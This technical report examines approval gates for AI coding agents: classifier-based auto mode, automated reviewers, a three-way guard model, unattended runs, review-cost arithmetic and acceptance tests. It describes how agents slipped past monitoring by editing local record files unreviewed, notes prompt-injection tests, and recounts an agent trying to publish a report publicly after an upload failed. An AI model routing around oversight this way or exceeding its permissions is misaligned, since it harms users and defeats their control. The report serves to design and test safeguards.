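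Prohibitions need less precision than approvals. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that the reason for it no longer applies. But the classifier looks for the ban in the conversation each time, so the ban can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message that contained it. When a block must be guaranteed, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces separately.

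### A stress test built around unclear requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose limits are easy to misread. They wrote 128 requests to delete git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many objects they could cover and whether production systems were at risk. In one, a user wants to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but another job with the same ticket number must not be cancelled. For each request, a fixed list defined which objects the user had authorised.

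The agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes. Another Claude model labeled each change by comparing it with the list. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44.

| | Harmful actions | Missed | Harmless actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits inside the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

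The result in the last row follows from the design of auto mode, which allows these edits without sending them to the classifier. The test kept its records of jobs and stored files in ordinary files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the record instead. Ji and colleagues consider this their most consequential finding. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, since removing a line from a local file wouldn't delete anything from a real storage service. But some projects contain files that control live systems, such as Terraform configurations, and editing one can cause damage once another program applies the change.

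In the other 64 misses, which didn't involve file edits, the classifier saw the command and still allowed it. It allowed 70.3% of the harmful actions of this kind. Across all actions, including file edits, auto mode missed 94.4% of the harmful ones when the request named a single object and 77.6% when the request was broadest. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats large batches as suspicious but doesn't check whether each object belongs to the user. It can't easily check this without the tool results. The mix of tasks also differed between the single-object and broadest requests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

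In auto mode, the agent finished 42 of the 128 tasks safely, only slightly more than the 38 it finished safely without any checks. The whole improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where safe results rose from 14 to 19. Ji and colleagues credit the classifier, but it correctly blocked only one harmful restart in those tasks and wrongly blocked 13 legitimate ones. Each request ran once per mode, so chance may explain much of the gain.

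### Why the published figures differ so much

In August 2026 Anthropic published more favourable evidence. It came from the comparison of flagged sessions already described, from two weeks of attacks on the classifier by the British AI safety company Apollo Research, and from prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

| Evidence | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
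| Anthropic, 52 overeager actions | Harmful actions that passed | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Harmful actions that passed, on unclear requests | 81.0% |
| Anthropic, flagged sessions | Sessions with serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested | 2.4% in auto mode, 6.3% with manual approval |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks that passed | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Trajectory Labs | Prompt injections that succeeded | None in auto mode |

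Ji and colleagues say that their 81.0% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They always placed forbidden objects beside permitted ones, which happens less often in ordinary work. They also counted every action on an unauthorised object as harmful, including minor ones in a test environment. Anthropic's 52 actions were bad enough for someone to refuse or flag them, so they were probably easier to recognise. For an agent that works among colleagues' jobs and branches, the miss rate is probably higher than 17%, though perhaps not as high as 81%.

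The figures for flagged sessions, including the 2.4%, don't measure the classifier's miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it would let through. A session can be free of serious harm because the agent never attempted any.

Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether false blocks increased, so the classifier may have caught more attacks partly by blocking more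 actions in general.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks turned off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against OpenAI's Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so the reviewer seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

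These attacks were also set in advance. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, cites an August 2026 attack that worked against auto mode, though it was tested in very few trials, and argues that only isolation can provide a security boundary.

### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex requests approval only for actions outside the agent's sandbox, such as using the network or changing a file elsewhere. When automatic review is on, a separate agent answers these requests. OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

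*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720, but an automated reviewer judged them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

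The reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier. It reads the messages the agent has shown the user and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore read the preview from a dry run and might notice that the list of accounts included the wrong customers. This access also means that an attacker's text or the agent's explanations could influence it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, although Trębacz and colleagues don't say how. No published test compares the two designs on the same actions with everything else held constant.

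OpenAI's error rates measure something different from Anthropic's, though they look better. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, but these were all synthetic, while Anthropic's 52 were real. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When destructive deletions and data tampering are included, the rate falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

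The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals rather than false blocks, because users also approve harmful requests.

Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one retry of one denied action, and the approval covers only that exact action. The retry still goes back to the reviewer, a model that treats the user's approval as evidence and can refuse the action again.

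Automatic review has a gap much like the one Ji and colleagues found in auto mode. It examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent can damage files in its own workspace without review.

### A guard that can ask

Auto mode's classifier can only allow or block an action. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) argue in *SAFETY SENTRY* that a guard should have a third option, asking the user. Some actions are fine, some are unacceptable whatever the user wants, and some depend on a detail that only the user can supply. Their small guard model therefore chooses between executing, asking and refusing.

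The model assigns a probability to each answer: *p*<sub>E</sub> for executing, *p*<sub>A</sub> for asking and *p*<sub>R</sub> for refusing. If refusing is the most probable, the guard refuses. Otherwise it calculates

*q* = *p*<sub>E</sub> / (*p*<sub>E</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>)

and executes the action if *q* is at least as high as a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose the probabilities are 0.51 for executing, 0.34 for asking and 0.15 for refusing. Then *q* is 0.60, so the guard executes the action at a threshold of 0.50 and asks the user at 0.68. An operator can make the guard more cautious without retraining it, and no threshold can turn a refusal into permission. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

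Chen and colleagues trained the guard on 7,767 labelled actions, many of them from real office software, and tested it on 1,436 more. They kept an email service out of the training to see how the guard would handle something new.

| | Correct decisions | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, main test | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, main test | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
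| Safety Sentry, new email service | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, new email service | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Safety Sentry's lead over Opus on the main test partly reflects its training. It had learned from thousands of examples when its creators think it should ask and when it should execute, while Opus had only a written prompt. On the email service, the lead shrank from 18 points to fewer than five, and Safety Sentry asked unnecessarily three times as often as on the main test.

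Safety Sentry could also follow a user's stated preferences. The team added a short description of the user to some actions that changed the correct answer. Safety Sentry's accuracy fell slightly, from 88.4% to 87.0%, while Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. The descriptions explicitly mentioned the relevant tools or names, so real preferences would be harder to apply.

Asking is useful only if the user considers the question. Asking was the correct answer in 34% of cases in the main test, a mixture the team chose to teach and test all three answers. Ordinary work would surely contain fewer such cases, but a guard that asked the user about one in three actions would bring back approval fatigue. Each check also took 1.57 seconds, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own step.

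### Which mode a new session starts in

Most people probably keep whatever mode a product starts in, and the two companies have made opposite choices.

| Session | Starting mode in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor | Auto mode |
| Claude Code run from a script or Anthropic's developer toolkit | Manual approval |
| Claude Code in an organisation using its configuration for US health-privacy law | Manual approval |
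| Codex in the ChatGPT desktop app | Approval by the user at the sandbox boundary |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview for Team customers, and it was off by default in the desktop app. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on Enterprise plans and through cloud providers still began with manual approval. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider. Users whose settings specify another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

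OpenAI recommends starting with the mode in which the user answers requests. According to *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, users must enable automatic review in the settings before they can choose it. Enabling it only adds it to a menu and doesn't change existing chats.

### Can a classifier consent for the user?

An "allow" from a classifier doesn't meet the conditions for explicit consent. The classifier has no authority over the user's files or a company's customers, and in auto mode it usually isn't shown the action's effects. Claude Code does handle silence properly, since it refuses an action when the classifier returns no verdict. But the classifier can only judge whether the user has already consented, or whether the action is harmless enough not to need consent.

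Defenders of this arrangement compare it with human reviewers. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic, who said that auto mode's risks, such as prompt injection and data leaks, are "far lower than the average human reviewer". Almost everyone at Anthropic uses it, according to the company's staff. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* notes that a 17% miss rate lets through about one dangerous action in six, but weighs this against how people handle approval prompts. The classifier compares well with someone who approves by reflex, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did with a dangerous command. A click from someone who hasn't read the request doesn't meet the conditions for consent either.

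But a classifier as good as the average reviewer may still be worse than a careful one. In March Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists, as a risk of scheduled work, that a classifier may approve actions in place of a person. Soldani recommends that any organisation adopting Claude Code first decide which mode each group of employees starts in and who may change it.

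Soldani's question has become more pressing since auto mode became the default. A user who deliberately switches it on has given broad standing permission, but one who just keeps the default may have seen only a one-time notice. If an agent then refunds 200 customers by mistake, the company can find the classifier's decision but may not find anyone who agreed to the refunds.

The defenders have the better argument about preventing harm in routine work, although most of their evidence comes from Anthropic. Their argument doesn't extend to actions that need someone's authority. The classifier is weakest at deciding whether the user's words cover an action, which is the most important decision for a permanent deletion or a large payment.

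In auto mode, developers can require a person to approve those actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, they can mark a tool on an MCP server as `requiresUserInteraction`, which sends every call to the user instead of the classifier. The software company could mark its tool for live account deletions this way and leave builds, tests and file searches to auto mode.

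## Running gated agents unattended: cost, rollout and tests

A tool that requires a person's answer only works when someone is available to give one. The software company wants its account clean-up to run every Sunday at two in the morning, when the manager who has to approve the deletions is asleep. In an unattended run like this, the harness can stop and wait, queue the request and carry on with other work, choose an action that someone can reverse later, or rely on consent the manager gave beforehand. Whichever it does, it should treat the lack of an answer as a refusal.

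### Why silence should mean no

A wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong approval. If the harness refuses on Sunday night, 212 unused accounts stay in the database until the manager approves a fresh list on Monday. If it deletes them and the list was wrong, nobody can get the data back. Counting silence as consent would also let the deletion go ahead if the approval request landed in a spam folder. An attacker who had taken over the agent would only have to wait until the office was empty.

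Waiting for approval can cause damage, for example when a faulty program is adding thousands of dollars an hour to a cloud bill. The owner should decide in advance which programs the agent may shut down without approval in such an emergency. The agent's other proposals would still need approval.

A harness can accidentally treat silence as consent. ConnectOnion's *No Dialog Is Not Approval* (2026) describes an automatic mode whose fixed rules allowed a call, denied it or asked the user. The rules ran only if the program could open a dialog, so one-off runs from the command line skipped them. ConnectOnion now applies the same rules everywhere and changes only "ask" to "deny" when nobody can answer. Denying every call in those runs would also have closed the gap, but it would have made the mode useless for reading files, making reversible edits and running tests.

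The harness may be unable to detect whether a user is present. If an agent in Claude Code's auto mode tries to delete the user's home directory or another critical folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. Otherwise, according to Anthropic, Claude Code denies the command, gives the agent instructions on what to do instead and lets the session continue. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

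According to Cursor's *Using Headless CLI*, administrators can forbid unattended runs for their team, but a run continues if the program can't load the team's settings. Cursor describes the setting as a usage policy, not a security boundary. A company that needs a firm ban has to enforce it elsewhere, for example by withholding credentials from the machines that run scheduled jobs.

### What current agents do when nobody can answer

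If an action needs approval and no user is present, most command-line agents whose manuals cover this case refuse it. Gemini CLI then treats a rule to ask the user as a denial, according to Google's *Policy engine*. Caliban, a smaller agent, does the same and returns an error that suggests a remedy, according to its *Headless & Audit*. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor also limit unattended runs, but they differ in what they do without asking. The Codex entries below come from OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*.

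| Command | What runs without approval | What happens to the rest | Option that removes most limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: `claude -p` | Reading project files, read-only shell commands, calls that match the user's rules | Denied | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| Codex: `codex exec` | Reading files | A read-only sandbox blocks changes | `--sandbox danger-full-access` |
| Cursor: `agent -p` | Editing project files, shell commands that are on a list or can run in a sandbox | Rejected | `--force` |

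A nightly job that formats source code would therefore work in Cursor but fail in Codex until someone allowed it to write. The quickest fix is often the option in the last column, which permits far more than the job needs. OpenAI advises giving each job the least permission it needs and reserving full access for a controlled environment such as an isolated container. Cursor's sample script for automated code review uses `--force`, although the only change it has the agent make is to write `review.txt`, which the agent could normally do without that option.

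The names of these settings are easy to misread. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies every call that would otherwise have prompted the user, while caliban's mode of the same name allows them all. OpenAI explains that under the `never` approval policy, Codex never stops to ask. This is cautious inside a sandbox, because the agent can't get permission to leave, but combined with full access it lets the agent do anything.

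Toolkits for building agents, such as those from OpenAI and TanStack, usually pause when an action needs approval instead of refusing it. If nobody responds, the action still doesn't run, provided that the surrounding program handles the pause correctly. OpenAI's *Results and state* warns that the final answer of an interrupted run can be empty. A scheduler that checks only for crashes would record that run as finished, so it needs a separate status for runs awaiting approval.

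### Stopping, queueing and finding another route

Stopping is the simplest choice, and it delays little else if the gated action is the last step. The clean-up job can save its list of accounts, mark itself as waiting and exit. If the deletion comes first and an hour of unrelated work follows, stopping delays that work unnecessarily.

In that case the harness can queue the deletion and let the agent continue with anything that doesn't depend on it. The agent could still check for duplicate invoices, but it shouldn't report how much storage the clean-up freed. The queued request should include the preview, the user's original instructions and a list of the steps that depend on the deletion. As with any stale preview, the harness has to rerun this preview before the manager sees it.

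GitHub, which hosts software projects, has built a product around queued actions. GitHub (2026) released GitHub Agentic Workflows as a public preview in June, with agents that run in a sandbox and have only read permission by default. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets out how such an agent gets anything done:

1. The agent calls a tool to request an operation, such as opening an issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs).
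2. A gateway checks the format of the request and writes it to a file. The gateway has no access to GitHub's API.
3. When the agent has finished, a separate job with write permission reads the file.
4. That job removes dangerous content, enforces limits on the number of operations, and carries out the requests that pass.

The agent can also refer to a new issue in later requests before the issue exists, by giving it a temporary ID beginning with `aw_`. The second job replaces this ID with the real issue number. Anyone reading the queue can recognise the ID as a placeholder, which avoids the problem with invented account numbers. The mandatory outputs include `noop`, `missing_tool` and `report_incomplete`, so an agent can record why it made no change.

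GitHub's design doesn't require anyone to approve the queue, because GitHub argues that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. It relies instead on limits that the workflow's author sets in advance. An agent can comment only on the item that triggered the workflow, or on one that the author named, unless the author explicitly lets it choose. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can stay within these limits and still produce something inappropriate that looks legitimate. That risk may be tolerable for a comment on an issue, but actions on customer accounts need a stronger gate.

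A reversible route is often better still. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that repairs code after an automatic test fails. The agent has read permission and saves its repair as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines. A second job, which has write permission but not the key for calling the model, applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request. The main code stays unchanged until a developer accepts the repair. In the account clean-up, the agent could similarly add the accounts to a list for closure without locking anyone out.

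The operator should choose the reversible route, because an agent may choose a worse one. Anthropic describes an incident among its own staff in which an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do, but an unattended run would have had no user to ask.

Claude Code also loses a safeguard in these runs. In an interactive session, auto mode prompts the user after blocking three actions in a row. In a scripted run, where it can't prompt anyone, it blocks the action but lets the agent keep trying. Each attempt is another chance for something harmful to get through, so a nightly job should stop itself after a few blocked actions.

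### Consent given in advance

The manager can also give a narrow standing permission before going home, for example to delete accounts that automated tests created. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode supports this. It runs calls that match the user's rules and denies any others that would need a prompt. It also denies calls to tools that the developer has marked as always requiring a person, even if a rule matches them. The company can therefore leave the tool for deleting customer accounts in the nightly job without the risk that a broad rule will approve its use.

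An agent's credentials should cover only what it has permission to do. Soldani warns that a scheduled cloud routine in Claude Code runs with every credential connected to the account, so a job that needs only the customer database might also have access to the company's email and chat. Running the job from a separate account with access only to that database limits the damage a mistaken approval can cause.

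Administrators can similarly reduce false blocks on routine work by giving Anthropic's classifier a list of the code repositories, storage buckets and web domains their organisation trusts. The list covers only the flow of data. The agent may send files to a listed bucket, but the classifier doesn't treat the listing as permission to delete the bucket's contents.

### When a review is worth its cost

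Some actions aren't worth reviewing. For one action, let *p* be the chance that it is harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the review catches, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the review in attention, delay and false blocks. The review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss (both numbers are illustrative), its expected loss without a review is $50. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command.

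| Reviewer | Share of harm caught | Expected saving per action |
|---|---|---|
| A person like Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $6.80 |
| The auto mode classifier | 89% | $44.50 |
| The same person, in addition to the classifier | 0.6 points more | $0.28 |

The last row matters to a company that already uses a classifier. For a second reviewer, *d* should count only the harm that the reviewer catches and the classifier misses. At 28 cents an action, a second review of that quality hardly ever pays for itself. A careful reviewer who sees the action's effects would probably catch more of this harm, since Anthropic's classifier usually doesn't see them.

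Batching changes *c*. Assume that a reviewer's time costs $90 an hour, each preview takes 33 seconds to read, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and each interruption wastes five minutes.

| Cost per action | One request at a time | 20 requests together |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the preview | $0.83 | $0.83 |
| Interruption | $7.50 | $0.38 |
| Total | $8.33 | $1.21 |
| Share of harm the reviewer must catch to break even | 16.7% | 2.4% |

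If a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, interrupting them for each action isn't worthwhile, but asking them once about a batch of 20 is. Batching could change *d*, though, since people may skim the end of a long list. It also adds delay, which hardly matters for old accounts but could be expensive when the action is a repair to a failing website.

False blocks can cost more than the time reviewers spend reading. With the preview that let the least harm through, Hossain and colleagues' participants wrongly blocked 14.2% of harmless requests. If each false block wastes $10 of work, that adds $1.42 per action, and batched review must then catch 5.3% of the harm to pay for itself. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls adds four cents. At a 0.1% chance of harm, a classifier that catches 89% of it pays for itself once a mistake would cost about $50. Batched human review that catches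 13.6% pays for itself only when a mistake would cost more than $19,000.

Informative previews are also worth their cost by the same arithmetic. In that experiment, people took about 17 seconds longer per decision when the preview arranged the facts by consequence than when it gave a short description. The extra time costs 42 cents at the assumed wage, and the share of harm that people missed fell by 31 percentage points. With $50 at stake per action, that improvement is worth about $15. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary work, but it would have to shrink a great deal before it was worth less than the extra reading time.

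The test requires an estimate of *p*, which few companies know, although they can get a rough minimum by counting the actions that people refused or later had to undo. *L* should include losses that fall on customers, which an operator may be tempted to leave out. The test also treats a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 like a certain loss of $50, which is wrong for a business that couldn't survive the larger loss. Nor does it determine who may consent. If the accounts belong to the manager's department, the manager has to approve their deletion even when the expected saving is small.

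### What is known about lost productivity

Anthropic makes the largest claim about the benefit of fewer prompts. It reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, people who used it produced about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the comparison group or whether it adjusted for earlier output. Developers who delegate a lot of work to agents have the most reason to choose auto mode, so the people who chose it might have produced 25% more anyway. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality, or whether anyone accepted them.

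Anthropic could now make a better comparison, between Team and Enterprise users. Auto mode became the default on Team plans in August and on Enterprise plans later, so for a while the two groups had different defaults for reasons unrelated to any one developer's habits. If output rose more among Team users in that period, the default would be a more likely cause.

In the same announcement, Nuro, a self-driving technology company, reports using auto mode for research agents that work overnight and leave finished pull requests for review in the morning. Gusto, a payroll company, reports that the classifier blocked at least one call in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. That figure isn't enough to support Anthropic's reading that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". At a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 25 harmless calls would contain a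 block even if no agent tried anything harmful.

Researchers outside the vendors have measured smaller parts of the burden of approval. In Yan's study, people saved about 22 seconds when a model allowed the harmless actions first. In Wu and colleagues' SABER tests, the agent's rate of safely completing tasks was about nine percentage points lower with Caper than with no approval. These results come from short, artificial tasks, so they are a poor guide to what a team gains or loses over several months.

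Pinto and colleagues report that developers at Zup started with the company's agent in approval mode and moved to autonomous mode as they came to trust it. They consider this gradual shift critical to the agent's adoption, but give no figures for time saved or mistakes made. Their report supports offering both modes, but does not show how to decide whether that trust is justified.

### From previews to live runs

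The company can base that decision on previews. Before the clean-up tool deletes anything unattended, it produces previews, and someone checks each against the correct answer. If *n* independent previews contain no error, the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the value of *r* that solves

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For 300 previews, *r* is 0.99%. In general, *r* is roughly 3 divided by *n*, so showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean previews. If one preview is wrong and the company doesn't change the tool, it needs 473 previews in total to keep *r* below 1%. If it repairs the tool, it should start counting again, since the earlier previews came from different code.

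Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on how much a mistake costs. If a mistake costs $20 to correct, the expected loss is at most 20 cents per run. If it costs $50,000, the expected loss could be as much as $500 per run, and 300 clean previews are far too few to justify removing the gate.

The calculation also requires previews that are independent and resemble the later live runs. A single preview of 300 accounts doesn't count as 300 previews, because its errors can share a cause. If the database lacks logins through a partner's website, for example, the tool will misjudge all those customers. A month of previews on quiet weekdays doesn't cover the end of the tax year, and a new model, prompt or database can make the old previews irrelevant.

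If a checker finds no errors in 300 previews, the error rate is below about 1%, assuming the checker catches every error. The limit rises to about 2% if the checker catches half of them, and to about 7% if the checker catches 13.6%. Comparing the previews with a separate record, such as the partner's own list of logins, is therefore better than asking whether the accounts look right.

A job that runs every Sunday would take almost six years to produce 300 previews. The company can speed this up by running the tool on old copies of its database, where it already knows which customers came back. But copies from neighbouring weeks contain mostly the same customers, so these replays provide less evidence than the same number of independent previews.

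GitHub's *Staged Mode* supports a version of this process. The agent completes its work, but the second job only previews the issues, comments and other changes it would make. GitHub recommends running the workflow on a real event, reading the preview and adjusting the instructions until the output looks right, then turning staged mode off. Authors can also stage just one kind of output, such as pull requests, while comments go live. Staged mode is off by default, so a workflow makes real changes unless its author turns it on.

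Between previews and unattended live runs, the account tool should run live for a time with a token for each approved list. This tests the deletion itself, which previews don't. The manager could then give standing permission to delete the safest group, the accounts that automated tests created, with a low daily limit. The limit caps the loss while evidence accumulates, and any wrong deletion should send the tool back to previews. Soldani similarly thinks organisations should adopt agents only as fast as they can show evidence for the output.

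### Acceptance tests

Before the first live run, the company should test the gate itself, using the account tools described earlier and a copy of the database filled with invented customers.

```python
def test_plain_call_leaves_no_trace():
    before = read_everything()
    result = delete_inactive_accounts()        # no live argument
    assert result["effect"] == "would_delete"
    assert read_everything() == before

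def test_token_works_only_once():
    accounts = read_accounts()
    token = approve_current_list()
    delete_approved_accounts(token)
    restore_accounts(accounts)                 # but not the approval records
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        delete_approved_accounts(token)
    assert read_accounts() == accounts

def test_changed_list_needs_new_approval():
    token = approve_current_list()
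    add_inactive_account("Late Addition")
    accounts = read_accounts()
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        delete_approved_accounts(token)
    assert read_accounts() == accounts

def test_approval_expires(clock):
    accounts = read_accounts()
    token = approve_current_list()
    clock.advance(minutes=16)
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        delete_approved_accounts(token)
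    assert read_accounts() == accounts
```

The first test is to run the agent on a disposable file without the flag that permits changes, and check that the file stays the same. This test could have caught an error in Cursor's manual, which said that without `--force` the agent would only propose changes. A user discovered the error by accident and described it in a forum thread, *Agent -p without --force modifies .txt files*. The user had asked for more text in a file, and the agent rewrote it. The reply in the thread explained that `-p` only controls how the program prints its output and doesn't stop the agent from writing files. Cursor has since corrected the manual.

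The second test restores the accounts before it reuses the token. Otherwise, the handler would find no inactive accounts on the second call and reject it because the list had changed, so the test would pass even if tokens could be reused. For the same reason, the expiry test must not change the data, and no test account should reach the two-year cutoff during those 16 minutes.

The company should separately test what happens when nobody answers a request. It can run the whole job with no approver available and check that the job deletes nothing, leaves the request in the queue and reports that it is waiting. The test should start from the scheduler, because ConnectOnion's checks worked only in sessions with a dialog.

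The hardest part of testing that a dry run has no side effects is deciding what to check. `read_everything` should cover the database, files, outgoing email, usage quotas and requests to other services, but not the log that records the preview. It should also cover idempotency keys, because if a dry run stores its result under the key that the live run will use, the service may return the stored preview during the live run and delete nothing. For remote services, the test can replace the real server with one that records every request, and fail if any request would change something. This matters in GitHub's staged mode, where custom jobs have to check a variable before they act. If a job that posts to Slack lacks this check, the preview will send a real message.

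Tests like these are more reliable than reading the configuration. Google warns that Gemini CLI currently ignores policies stored in a project's folder, so a rule there that forbids a command looks correct but has no effect. Software updates can also change what an unattended job may do. Before version 2.1.302 of Claude Code, some scripted runs started in auto mode, but they now start with manual approval. This stricter default could stop a nightly job from working, and a later update could loosen something else. The company should rerun the tests after every update to the agent, the harness or the handler, before the next scheduled run.
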